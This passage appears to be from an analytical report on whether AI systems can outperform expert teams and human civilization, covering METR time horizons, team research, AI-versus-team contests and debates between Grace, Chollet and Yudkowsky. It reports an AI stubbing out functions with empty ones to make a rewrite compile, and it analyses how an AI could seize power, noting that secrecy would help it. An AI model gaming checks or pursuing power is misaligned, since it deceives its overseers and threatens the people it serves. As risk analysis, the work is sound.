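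Still, a factor of 33 is too large for bookkeeping alone to explain. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic checks. METR's number is probably valid for tidy tasks given to newcomers but misleading for messy jobs done by insiders, and a power grab would include many messy jobs.

### Other choices that move the result

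Researchers have measured how much several other choices matter.

A test against single experts has to account for the people who fail. METR averages only the successful attempts, so a task that one person finished in three hours and four people abandoned counts as a three-hour task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with the failures taken into account, and they rose by between 28% and 47%. Leaving out the failures makes the AI look worse than it is, while the testers' unfamiliarity with the project makes it look better.

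ErnestScribbler also asked what would happen if METR's testers as a group were faster or slower than they should be, by as much as one person typically differs from another. Every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, so five hours could become a little over two hours or more than eleven. The estimated speed of progress is less sensitive, as the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which could affect the doubling time too.

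Motivation can matter even more. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a different kind of horizon, the task length at which an AI's success rate drops to that of METR's human testers. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so the human and AI success curves can be almost parallel, and a small change can move the point where they cross a very long way. For Opus 4.5, they crossed at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The post warns against taking this figure seriously and also tries assuming that properly motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks. That assumption cuts the horizon to 35.9 minutes, with no change to the model or its answers.

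The choice of tasks matters too. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and one GPT-4 version's horizon fell by 57%. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and the original set had only 14 tasks in that range. Statistical mistakes add a smaller error. METR reported in March 2026 that correcting one in its curve-fitting had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

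Finally, the same proportional increase in human time can add different amounts of difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for the AIs as tasks that take thirty. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

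### What a win shows

If an AI beats a fair baseline, an employer could use it for that kind of task instead of one of the people tested, as long as somebody can catch the AI's failures. Over thousands of such tasks, this could change a whole industry. It may also speed up AI research, which consists partly of tasks like these.

METR's tasks leave out work that needs many people. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. In a true thousand-hour task, later steps depend on what went wrong in earlier ones. People usually collaborate on projects of that size, but every task in METR's set is self-contained, so a long time horizon does not show how an AI compares with an expert team.

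The tasks also take place entirely on a computer, and nobody tries to stop the AI from finishing them. A win is therefore evidence of what the AI can work out, but not of whether it could get a factory built or get people to follow its orders.

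## How to test an AI against expert teams

The obvious way to test an AI against an expert team is to hire a team, give both sides the same project and compare what they produce. Hardly anyone does this, because good teams are expensive. The attempts that METR collected for RE-Bench added up to about 570 hours, or three and a half months of one person's work. Ten specialists who spend six months on one project put in five years of work between them and produce a single result.

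Most of the evidence on how AI compares with expert teams comes from games, competitions, an experiment at a large company and institutions that do the same job as an AI. The teams range from strangers who met that morning to a government agency with decades of practice. Beating the strangers is weak evidence that an AI could beat the agency, so it helps to know what makes a team good.

### Why teams beat their best member, and why they often don't

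Members of a team can specialize, as the hypothetical chemist, lawyer and general did. They can also work in parallel, so ten people can search ten archives in the time one person needs to search one. When several people estimate the same quantity, some guess too high and others too low, so averaging their estimates cancels part of the error.

But team members also have to spend time keeping each other informed. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk, which is 45 pairs in a team of ten and 1,225 in a team of fifty. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, used this formula in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to help explain why adding programmers to a late project tends to make it later. Newcomers also need training, which takes other programmers away from their work. Output per person can fall even in very simple work. More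 than a century ago, the French engineer Max Ringelmann found that eight men pulling a rope together pulled less than four times as hard as one man.

A team can also have the right answer and not use it. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. The students repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time, although people who answered alone almost never made the mistake. An expert who is the only one to notice a flaw in a plan is in much the same position, and the flaw is usually harder to see than a difference in length between lines.

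A team's strength depends on how well its members work together as well as on how good each one is. Five champions who get in each other's way may do worse than the best of them would alone, and beating them is then an easier test for an AI than it seems.

### A worked example with averaged forecasts

Suppose several forecasters each predict where a storm will come ashore. Each is as likely to miss to the north as to the south, and each has a typical error (strictly, a standard deviation) of 100 kilometers. Let ρ be the correlation between any two forecasters' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if everybody always makes the same mistake. The typical error of the average of n forecasts is then

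100 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) kilometers.

If 25 forecasters are each typically off by 100 kilometers and their errors are independent, their average is typically off by 100/√25, or 20 kilometers. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.5, perhaps because everyone relies on the same weather model, the average is typically off by about 72 kilometers.

| Number of forecasters | Error of the average, independent errors | Error of the average, ρ = 0.5 |
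|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 km | 100 km |
| 5 | 45 km | 77 km |
| 25 | 20 km | 72 km |
| 1,000 | 3 km | 71 km |

When the errors are independent, each new forecaster reduces the team's error. If the correlation between errors (ρ) is 0.5, the team's error never falls below about 71 kilometers, however many people join, and 25 forecasters do only about as well as two independent ones.

An AI with a typical error of 50 kilometers would be twice as accurate as any of the forecasters. It would also beat the average of all 25 if their errors are correlated, but if their errors are independent, the average of just five would beat it. Testing the AI against one forecaster at a time could not show which is the case.

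Conversation can make people's errors more alike. In a 2011 experiment with 144 students in Zurich, Jan Lorenz and colleagues found that people who saw each other's guesses about facts such as crime figures made more similar guesses, but the group became no more accurate. Discussion sometimes helps, though. In the forecasting tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped run for American intelligence agencies, people working in teams were about 23% more accurate than people working alone. Team members shared articles and criticized each other's reasoning, which gave them new information but also more chances to copy each other.

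### Is there a general ability that groups have?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the factor behind this general intelligence. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, asked whether groups have a similar factor. If they do, a researcher could use a team's results on a few short tasks to predict how strong an opponent it would be for an AI on other tasks.

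Woolley and colleagues randomly assigned 699 people to 192 groups across two studies. In the first study, 40 groups of three worked for up to five hours on puzzles, brainstorming, moral decisions and negotiations. The second study used 152 groups of two to five people. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor accounted for a little over 40% of the variation in scores. In the first study, this factor also predicted how well a group played checkers against a computer.

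The factor had surprisingly little to do with the members' own intelligence. Across both studies, it correlated 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with the most intelligent member's. A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation between groups. The factor was more closely related to how well members read other people's emotions and how evenly they took turns speaking.

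Later researchers disagreed about this. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) reanalyzed the published data and argued that the evidence for a general factor was weak. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) ran three new studies with 312 people and found that individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and that turn-taking did not matter. Christoph Riedl and colleagues (2021), including Woolley, pooled 22 studies with more than 1,300 groups and again found a general factor. The way a group worked together predicted this factor better than the members' individual skill did.

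The factor probably exists in some form, but its independence from individual intelligence looks doubtful. The evidence also comes from strangers who did small tasks for an afternoon. A surgical team or a weapons laboratory chooses its members, trains them and replaces those who do badly, and none of these studies measured what that adds. Anyone choosing a human team to test an AI against can rely more safely on the team's record of good work together than on its members' test scores or a few hours of puzzles.

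### Games

The best-known match between one player and a crowd was a single chess game in 1999, with no AI opponent. Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played over the internet against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. The team voted on each move, with about a day to decide and advice from four young players. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

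He found it extremely hard, which suggests that the crowd played far better than its average member. Much of the credit belongs to Irina Krush, one of the four advisers, who organized the analysis with a small group of strong players. Near the end, an email delay kept Krush's recommendation off the voting page, and the voters picked a weaker move. The crowd was a large, improvised team that included a team of experts, but because moves were chosen by vote, the experts did not always decide.

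In May 2017 Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played one game against five leading Chinese professionals, who could discuss their moves. Each side had two and a half hours. The professionals resigned. In the same week AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, three games to none.

The five professionals were about as strong as any five people available, but they normally play alone and had no practice as a team. Go also gives a team little to divide up, since each side makes one move at a time. Discussion can help the players catch blunders, but they all have the same specialty, so they can't combine different kinds of knowledge as a chemist and a lawyer could. The five players together could not make up for AlphaGo's lead over one, but the match is weak evidence about work that needs many kinds of expert.

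### Programming, forecasting and hacking contests

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is a better test, because its contestants train as teams. Three students from one university share one computer and have five hours to write a correct and fast program for each problem. At the world finals in September 2025, 139 teams faced 12 problems. OpenAI's models solved all 12 under the same time limit, the best university team solved 11, and a Google DeepMind model solved 10, which would have placed it second among the universities.

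OpenAI's system beat some of the best-prepared student teams in the world, but each team had only three people working for five hours. That is 15 hours of work, less than half of one person's working week. The contest rules also made each team share one computer, while a company that wanted the problems solved would give everyone their own. The AI companies could run many attempts in parallel.

Metaculus, a forecasting site, has run contests between AI forecasting bots and a panel of its professional forecasters. In the spring of 2025, a team of the best bots finished about 20 points per question behind a panel of ten professionals, on a scale where zero means a tie. The panel is a fairly strong human team because its forecasts are averaged and its members have long public records. But the models behind those bots are far weaker than the ones available in late 2026, so the score is better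 treated as a baseline than as a measure of the current gap.

In hacking competitions called capture-the-flag contests, teams break into deliberately vulnerable programs to find hidden strings of text. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, arranged for AI teams to enter two of these contests in early 2025. The AI teams placed in the top 5% of about 400 teams in one and the top 10% of about 8,000 in the other.

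A percentile depends heavily on who signs up. Anyone can enter contests like these, and many of the teams are students or friends trying it for a weekend. An AI in the top 10% of 8,000 teams can still rank below hundreds of human teams, and a bank or a military would want its network defenders to come from those better teams. The result could also understate what current AI can do, since the models tested were from early 2025 and progress since then has been fast.

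### Pairs at Procter & Gamble

A field experiment at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble measured what AI adds to a person's work and what a second person adds. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 776 professionals (791 in the published version) to work on real product problems alone or with one colleague, and with or without AI. Each pair had one person from the commercial side and one from research and development. The AI was from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, which was current in 2024.

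Judges then rated the proposals' quality. The baseline is a person working alone without AI. The last column converts each gain into the rank an average proposal would have among the baseline ones, assuming the ratings follow a bell curve.

| Who did the work | Gain in quality, in standard deviations | Percentile among baseline proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Pair without AI | 0.24 | 59th |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 64th |
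| Pair with AI | 0.39 | 65th |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. This seems to be partly because the AI supplied expertise each person lacked. Without it, the technical people tended to propose technical solutions and the commercial people commercial ones, but with it both groups proposed a more even mix.

Every group in the experiment included at least one professional, so it did not test whether AI alone could replace a team. The teams were pairs formed for a one-day workshop. A real product team at such a company has laboratories, consumer tests and many months of work, and it would also have the AI.

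On average, the second person added almost nothing once AI was available. But pairs with AI were the most likely to produce proposals that ranked in the top tenth. That could matter more than the average to a company that will develop only its best idea.

### The National Hurricane Center

The strongest result against an established institution comes from weather forecasting. The National Hurricane Center issues the official American forecasts of where hurricanes will go and how strong they will be. Its experienced specialists study the output of many computer models before settling on a forecast.

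In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared Google DeepMind's model with the official forecasts. Through September 6 of the 2026 season, the model predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Its advantage reached 30% for forecasts five days ahead. The model had also beaten the official Atlantic forecasts at nearly every range in 2025, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), which makes it less likely that the 2026 results were luck.

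The AI model only matched the center's forecasts of strength. The best forecasts came from an older method that blends several models and corrects their known biases as the season goes on. The averaging example would lead us to expect this when the models' errors differ enough.

The center also gives up some accuracy on purpose. Its forecasters prefer to change the predicted path gradually, because officials who have begun an evacuation can't easily reverse it. A model can move the path back and forth every six or twelve hours. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, Google DeepMind's model had the smallest errors overall but jumped around much more than the official forecast. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center who compiled the figures, thought the official forecast had settled on the right path sooner.

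Even so, the AI beat a permanent expert team that had its normal tools, on the task the team exists to do. The forecasters could look at AI forecasts, so they had current technology. It is hard to say how much of the 30% comes from their preference for steady forecasts, but they are unlikely to have given up that much accuracy on purpose.

The win is also narrow. Predicting a storm's path is only part of the center's job, which also includes explaining the danger to people who have to act on it. Forecasters can check every prediction within days, and the AI model can learn from decades of past storms. Google DeepMind (2026) developed the model with forecasters at the National Hurricane Center, the UK Met Office and other agencies. The company reports that the model's three-day forecasts are as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain that would normally take about a decade.

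### Two software rewrites

Software companies have begun to use AI for jobs that would once have taken a team a year. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, consisted of 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust, a language that prevents many kinds of memory error. With a pre-release version of Anthropic's Fable 5, the rewrite took 11 days.

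Sumner spent about three hours discussing with the AI how to translate typical pieces of the program, and the AI wrote the conclusions into a guide. He then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. At peak, about 64 copies of the model worked at once. Some wrote code, while others, which saw only the finished changes, looked for reasons the code was wrong. Sumner monitored the work for most of the 11 days, and when something went wrong, he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

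Copies of the model interfered with each other's files within minutes of the start. When asked to make the program compile, the AI at first replaced troublesome functions with empty ones. The finished version passed the whole existing test suite, which makes more than a million checks, but Sumner's team later found 19 new faults. One arose because a line that looks nearly the same in both languages runs in Zig, but Rust leaves it out of the released program.

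Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year, so the AI did the work more than thirty times as fast. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices.

GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing platform, similarly used AI to rewrite the program that runs its Copilot coding agent. Stephen Toub, a Microsoft engineer, led the project, and the new version has more than 800,000 lines (Toub, 2026, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*). *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the AI cost about $120,000 and that the project took three weeks of Toub's time, spread over three and a half months. Toub estimates that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two (quoted in Downie, 2026, *Making the migration affordable*).

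GitHub advertised the migration of its Copilot runtime to Rust as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls that true only in a narrow sense, because the engineer, Toub, had teammates who reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the program to other software. The bill does not appear to include their time. But no human read all 800,000 lines, so the reviewers can't have checked most of the code as closely as they would a colleague's.

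Both cases are easy to overrate as tests, because no human team did the same job for comparison. The team-years are estimates by the two engineers in charge, who work for companies that sell the AI they used. Sumner also says his company would never have spent a year on the rewrite, so nobody was going to find out how long it would take by hand.

The task suits AI unusually well too. The old program specifies exactly what the new one should do, and the tests check whether it does. Engineer's Codex points out that a new product is harder, because people discover what they want from it by trial and error. The AI also had help from Sumner, who had written the first version of Bun himself and knew the program best.

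Unless the estimates are wrong by a very large factor, one expert supervising AI can now do the work of a small, competent team in translating a large program that already has good tests, and finish much sooner.

### How well organized the teams were

The table sorts the results by what kind of team stood on the human side.

| Contest | Human side | Kind of team | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasparov against the World, 1999 | Over 50,000 voters and four advisers | Improvised crowd | One human champion won |
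| AlphaGo, 2017 | Five top professionals, one game | Strong players, improvised team | AI won |
| Procter & Gamble, 2024 | Pairs, one day | Improvised pairs of professionals | A person with AI did at least as well |
| Hacking contests, 2025 | About 400 and 8,000 teams | Anyone who entered | AI in the top 5% and top 10% |
| Metaculus, 2025 | Ten professional forecasters | Established panel, combined by formula | Humans won |
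| ICPC finals, 2025 | Three students, five hours | Small and highly trained | OpenAI won; Google DeepMind behind the best team |
| Hurricane paths, 2026 | National Hurricane Center | Permanent institution with its own tools | AI won |
| Bun and GitHub rewrites, 2026 | Imagined teams working for a year or more | Never assembled | AI with a human supervisor, faster by estimate |

Only the hurricane comparison has a large standing institution on the human side, and the task there is a single kind of prediction. The ICPC teams are well organized but tiny. In the other rows the team was improvised, open to anyone, combined by a formula or hypothetical. None of the rows has an organization on the scale of Los Alamos. (Whether AI can solve problems that every such organization has failed to solve is a different test, with civilization as the comparison class.)

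In late 2026, AI beats expert teams at some tasks, mainly those whose results can be checked quickly and reliably. It may also beat them at long projects that mix many kinds of expertise, but the evidence is still thin. In these tests, as in METR's, nobody was trying to stop the AI. A test closer to a power grab would have a bank's own security staff defend a copy of their network for a month, with their usual software and AI systems, while the AI being tested tried to get in.

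## Whether beating every person amounts to beating civilization

Google DeepMind's hurricane model predicts storms' paths better than the National Hurricane Center, but it learned from decades of measurements by satellites, aircraft and weather stations that people built. An AI could likewise be better than every person at almost every mental task and still owe most of what it can do to civilization. People disagree about how well such an AI would do against everyone else combined.

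### Grace's argument

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that an AI somewhat more capable than the most capable human might not gain much power. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, such as the risk of human extinction.) She calls such a system superhuman, so she is comparing AI with a single person. She thinks people are powerful largely because they share their small discoveries and accumulate them over generations. She mostly rejects the claim, common at the start of introductions to AI risk, that humans dominate other animals because humans are more intelligent.

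She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in America today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean, along with furniture and electronics. Much of what Bob has came from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them, and very little came from his own. Bob can also use banks and the internet to coordinate with far more people than Alice, who might attend an occasional meeting of several tribes.

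An AI as intelligent as a person, but without access to any of this, would be in Alice's position. With access, it would be more like a clever person today, which is a smaller advantage than it sounds. Grace points out that present-day geniuses live much like everyone else. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Somebody twice as smart as anyone else would still have only the same medicines available to them.

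Grace's example of what a society can do is the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann among them. She allows that the project might have taken twice as much labor without a few individuals, although she suspects that they mostly ran things and did less of the science. If a hundred thousand people can make a fantastic new weapon, she writes, nobody should expect an entity somewhat smarter than one person to make a better one, because that expectation is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

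The factor oversimplifies the comparison. Most of the project's workers were construction workers or building operators, whom an AI without machines could not have replaced, however clever it was. An AI that only had to replace the physicists would have had to match a few thousand people. But the argument does not need the exact number, because if one excellent scientist speeds up such a project only slightly, a somewhat better one speeds it up only slightly more.

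Much depends on how far AI systems exceed human ability. Grace accepts that AI systems together as capable as a million present-day civilizations could probably take over the world, but she doubts that systems slightly more capable than von Neumann could.

### People with current tools

Grace also thinks "human level" keeps rising, because people keep getting better tools. An AI agent that made pictures by itself would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022, who had image-generating software. If people can soon use every new AI ability as a tool, an AI acting on its own may never get far ahead of them at important tasks.

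Grace expects AI agents to have a clear lead over people with tools when events move quickly, and a much smaller one in large, slow projects such as advanced science. Similarly, someone good at mental arithmetic uses it all day in small decisions where nobody else would bother to get out a calculator, but for a decision as large as buying a house, getting out the calculator is worth the trouble.

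This reply works only if people have tools about as good as the AI they face. An AI company has its newest model before anyone else does, so if that model caused the trouble, most of the people resisting it would be using older ones. The faster AI is improving at the time, the more this matters, because a lead of, say, six months would mean a larger difference in ability.

### Organizations as superhuman intelligences

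François Chollet, who created the AI programming library Keras, had already made a more sweeping argument of this kind in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky's response for MIRI, *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), quotes the essay at length. Chollet argues that most human intelligence is outside our brains, in books, computers, mathematics and institutions. He writes that a smart human raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape". He thinks no individual could build an AI smarter than a human, but civilization might, after countless people have worked on it. He concludes that a superhuman AI could not build an AI better than itself either, "no more than any of us can".

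Ramez Naam made a related claim in 2010, which Vinding quotes in *When Machines Improve Machines*. According to Naam, superhuman intelligences already exist, in the form of people working together with software and large stores of knowledge. One of his examples is the chipmaker Intel, which also improves itself. Its engineers design faster chips, which go into the computers that help them design the next ones. Yet Intel did not take off. Like most large technology companies, it grew more slowly in percentage terms as it got bigger.

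Vinding adds that Intel itself depends on the rest of the economy. He argues that if a million times as many programmers suddenly started working on better software, they would soon run short of hardware and energy, and the problem would become how to grow the whole economy.

In a 2014 passage that Gwern quotes, Naam rightly compares an AI with the whole team that built it, and imagines an AI twice as intelligent as that team. He calculates that if designing a mind gets harder with the square of the mind's intelligence, the AI could design a mind only about 70% as intelligent as itself, because twice the ability multiplies the result by √2, or about 1.4, and 1.4 is 70% of 2. This assumes that the team could build only a mind as intelligent as itself, but in the example it has already built one twice as intelligent. Starting from there, the AI could design a mind about 2.8 times as intelligent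 as the team, which is above the AI's own level of 2. If each new AI designed the next, the gains would still shrink, and intelligence would level off at four times the team's. The case against runaway growth therefore survives, but it depends on difficulty growing with the square of intelligence. Naam takes the square from an analogy with computational chemistry, where the work grows at least that fast with the size of the problem, and nobody knows whether designing minds is similar.

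If companies count as superhuman intelligences, then an intelligence can be superhuman without threatening everyone. Grace makes a similar argument by replacing "AI" with "corporation" in the usual case for AI doom. The premises sound about as plausible, but people do not generally expect corporations to end the world.

The comparison with companies is less reassuring than it looks. Companies act slowly, and they consist of people, who can object, resign or call the police. An AI better than every employee at every job would have neither limitation. Companies have not always been harmless either. By the early nineteenth century, the East India Company had its own army and ruled much of India.

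### Henrich's evidence on culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has the best-known evidence that people depend on shared knowledge. Grace calls his book, *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), the canonical reference for her claim, though she admits she has not read it. In a lecture on the book, Henrich described the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who became trapped along Cooper Creek in the Australian interior in 1861. They could not fish or hunt well enough to live. Local people gave them fish, and they ate nardoo, a fern that is poisonous unless prepared properly. The local people knew how to prepare it, but Burke and Wills did not learn the whole method, and both died.

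A profile of Henrich by the Canadian research organization CIFAR describes a larger disaster, in which Sir John Franklin and 128 officers and crew died after ice trapped their ships off King William Island, in a region of the Canadian Arctic where Inuit had lived for centuries. The profile also reports that chimpanzees and orangutans do almost as well as human toddlers on tests of spatial reasoning, tool use, cause and effect, and quantity, and that the toddlers are far ahead only at learning from others.

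*What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) describes an experiment that shows how such knowledge builds up. Volunteers learned to tie rock-climbing knots or edit a picture, then taught the next "generation" of volunteers. Some learners could copy several teachers, and others had fewer. By the last generation, the worst performer in the group with more teachers was better than the best performer in the group with fewer. Both groups included naturally gifted people, but only the group with more teachers improved on what earlier generations had done.

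This is strong evidence against the idea that a brain is powerful by itself, but weaker evidence about AI. Burke could not quickly absorb what the people at Cooper Creek knew, whereas a language model has already been trained on much of what people have written. Grace concedes this, and her best guess is that AI systems will easily do better than humans at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating, which may leave them in an even stronger position than the usual argument assumes.

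However, some knowledge is not written down. Henrich and Muthukrishna report research showing that countries rarely succeed in a new industry unless they already have related ones, apparently because much of the skill passes only from person to person. Grace gives the example of a factory owner who benefits from the work of the people who designed the factory without being able to explain that work. An AI could learn some of this knowledge from cameras, machines and conversations with staff, but that would take time and cooperation.

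### Yudkowsky's answer to Chollet

Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet, published by MIRI, is directed at a general rule that seems to lie behind Chollet's essay. He disputes the idea that if civilization has put a lot of effort into a problem, no single agent can get much further alone. Chess is a counterexample, because people had studied it for centuries and written many books about it before IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion. A defender of Chollet therefore has to explain how designing AI differs from chess.

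The other main example in MIRI's reply is AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go in three days without recorded human games, so one program could replace civilization's accumulated knowledge of Go. No human genius could have worked out all of Go strategy alone and then beaten the masters, because human players depend on centuries of recorded games.

Go is an unusually easy case because a program can play millions of games against itself and learn at once who won, while someone testing a drug has to wait to see whether patients recover. Vinding makes a different objection about AlphaZero, a successor that also plays chess. Its day of practice followed decades of work by many people on the hardware and algorithms.

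That is true, but Chollet's conclusion still does not follow. An AI that surpasses people by building on everything they have made has still surpassed them. Its reliance on the work of past engineers cannot slow it down, although the living people who supply its electricity or replacement chips can, by stopping.

### How much of civilization is working on the problem

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) replied to an argument like Grace's before she wrote hers. The reply starts with a calculation meant to make civilization look unbeatable. Seven billion people have about 100 billion neurons each, with about 1,000 connections per neuron that fire about 100 times a second. Multiplied together, these come to nearly 10^26 operations per second, which an AI would seemingly have to match.

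He then gives reasons why so little of that total goes into any one scientific problem:

- Most people are not scientists, and most scientists work on something else.
- Scientists sleep, fill in forms and spend decades in school, where each of them has to learn again what others already know.
- They can share ideas only by speaking and writing, so listeners have to reconstruct each thought for themselves.
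- Institutions discard some good contributions and steer able people toward unimportant problems.
- Even a scientist who is concentrating uses the brain inefficiently, much as a person doing long multiplication loses to a pocket calculator.

After all these deductions, Yudkowsky suspects that the remaining computing power is quite low, perhaps low enough for a moderately well-funded project to buy. He says this is a large part of why he thinks a moderately well-designed AI could overshadow human civilization.

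Yudkowsky also raises an objection in the style of the economist Robin Hanson, that AIs might have to spend most of their time supporting themselves, just as people can't all do science because somebody has to grow food and run the power stations. He answers that a dull job occupies a person's whole brain, whereas an AI could earn money with a small part of its computing power and use the rest for research.

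The deductions are real, but Yudkowsky puts no numbers on most of them, and some are reversible. Hardly any physicists were working on a bomb in 1940, but by 1944 a large share of the best ones were, because governments had decided it mattered. A civilization that noticed an AI trying to seize power could likewise move people onto the problem. The inefficiency Yudkowsky describes is greatest while nobody is paying attention, which suggests secrecy would help the AI a lot.

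The list also concerns thinking, particularly about AI algorithms and protein structure. People waste effort in steelmaking too, but a better mind would still need a furnace to make steel.

### Best-member and pooled-effort tasks

Grace and Yudkowsky can both be right, because extra people help much more with some tasks than with others. In a footnote, Grace imagines rating mathematics problems by difficulty. Several people can solve level 9 problems, but nobody can solve level 10 problems, so humanity as a whole can't solve them either. The first AI to solve a level 10 problem might be only slightly better than the best mathematician, yet it would surpass humanity at that task.

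On a best-member task, a group does only as well as its best member, so an AI that beats every member has also beaten the group. For example, an AI that solves a problem nobody else could, as AI did with several famous mathematical problems in 2026, has beaten civilization at that problem, even if it is only slightly better than the best mathematician.

A bigger population helps a little, because its best member is likely to be better. If ability follows a bell curve, a one-in-a-thousand person is about 3.1 standard deviations above the average and a one-in-eight-billion person is about 6.3, so making a group eight million times as large only about doubles its best member's lead over the average.

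Building an industry is a pooled-effort task: the group's result grows with the number of people working. If they lose nothing by working together, the result is the sum of what each person would produce alone, a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ. An AI 10% better than the best builder would then produce less than two good builders working together.

Many tasks require both single ideas and pooled effort. Mathematicians divide a proof into smaller results, and a level 10 problem may turn out to consist of twenty problems at level 9. Pooling effort can also help when finding a single idea depends partly on luck. Suppose 100 scientists each try a different approach to finding a cure, and each has a 1% chance of success this year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An AI with a 10% chance would be ten times as likely to succeed as any one of them, but still much less likely than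 the group. If all 100 were trying the same approach, though, their joint chance would be close to 1%, and the AI would be ahead.

Grace's footnote therefore covers fewer cases than it seems to. It applies when one mind has to hold the whole problem, and when ability matters more than the number of attempts.

### The parallel exponent

Pooled effort usually involves some waste. Researchers who work in parallel, for example, duplicate some of each other's work. Economists model this with a parallel exponent, λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls the stepping-on-toes parameter. In these models, n people working at the same time produce as much as n^λ people would if no effort were wasted.

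If λ is 1, 100 people get 100 times as much done as one. If λ is 0.5, they get only 10 times as much done, and doubling their number raises output by about 41%. If λ is 0, they get no more done than one person would.

An AI is worth w workers here if it gets as much done alone as w average people would without any waste. It matches a team of n average people when w = n^λ. The table gives the required w for the roughly 400 engineers who designed a chip in Bostrom's example, and for Grace's hundred thousand people.

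| Parallel exponent λ | To match 400 people | To match 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 100,000 |
| 0.75 | 89 | 5,623 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 316 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 18 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

The top row shows Grace's factor of 100,000. If λ is 0.5, the AI has to be worth only about 316 average workers, the square root of 100,000.

That is still a lot. Suppose the best person in a field is worth ten average workers, and an AI is three times as good as that person. The AI is worth 30 workers, which is a crushing lead over every individual. It would beat the hundred thousand if λ were 0.25, but it would fall short by a factor of about ten at 0.5 and almost 190 at 0.75. (An AI company could also run many copies of the same AI, which would raise w but bring in losses of its own.)

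In the formula, some of Yudkowsky's deductions reduce n. Suppose that, of eight billion people, one in 10,000 works on the relevant problem for about a quarter of the hours in a week, and that half of that time goes to meetings and paperwork. That leaves the equivalent of 100,000 people thinking about the problem around the clock. These fractions are invented but not outlandish. Communication by speech lowers λ instead, and a λ of 0.5 reduces the 100,000 to 316. A very good AI might then beat all eight billion people, at least until they reorganize.

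A low exponent does not always help the AI. If extra chemists add little because they get in each other's way, one much better chemist may well outdo them. But if they add little because everyone is waiting six months for the same experiment, the better chemist has to wait too, and any mind, however good, would find it hard to become worth 316 workers in that laboratory.

### What evidence there is on λ

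Nobody has measured λ for a whole civilization, and the available evidence points to different values depending on what people are doing.

Ringelmann's eight men pulled less than four times as hard as one man, so 8^λ was less than 4 and λ was below two-thirds. This is evidence about rope pulling, and maybe about other group work where people can slack off unnoticed, but we can infer little from it about laboratories.

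For research, Forethought uses a λ of 0.75, following an assumption by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. In its equation, the growth rate of technology is proportional to S^λ × A^(−β), where S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If technology grows at a constant rate, that rate is λ/β times the growth rate of the number of researchers.

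λ is hard to estimate from history. If twice as many scientists make the same progress as before, they may be duplicating work, which would mean a lower λ, or the easy discoveries may have run out, which would mean a higher β. With λ at 1, the estimate of β for 1930 to 2015 is 3.1. With λ at 0.75, Forethought uses 2.4. Research effort grew by about 4.3% a year over that period, so the formula predicts technological growth of about 1.4% a year with the first pair of values and 1.3% with the second.

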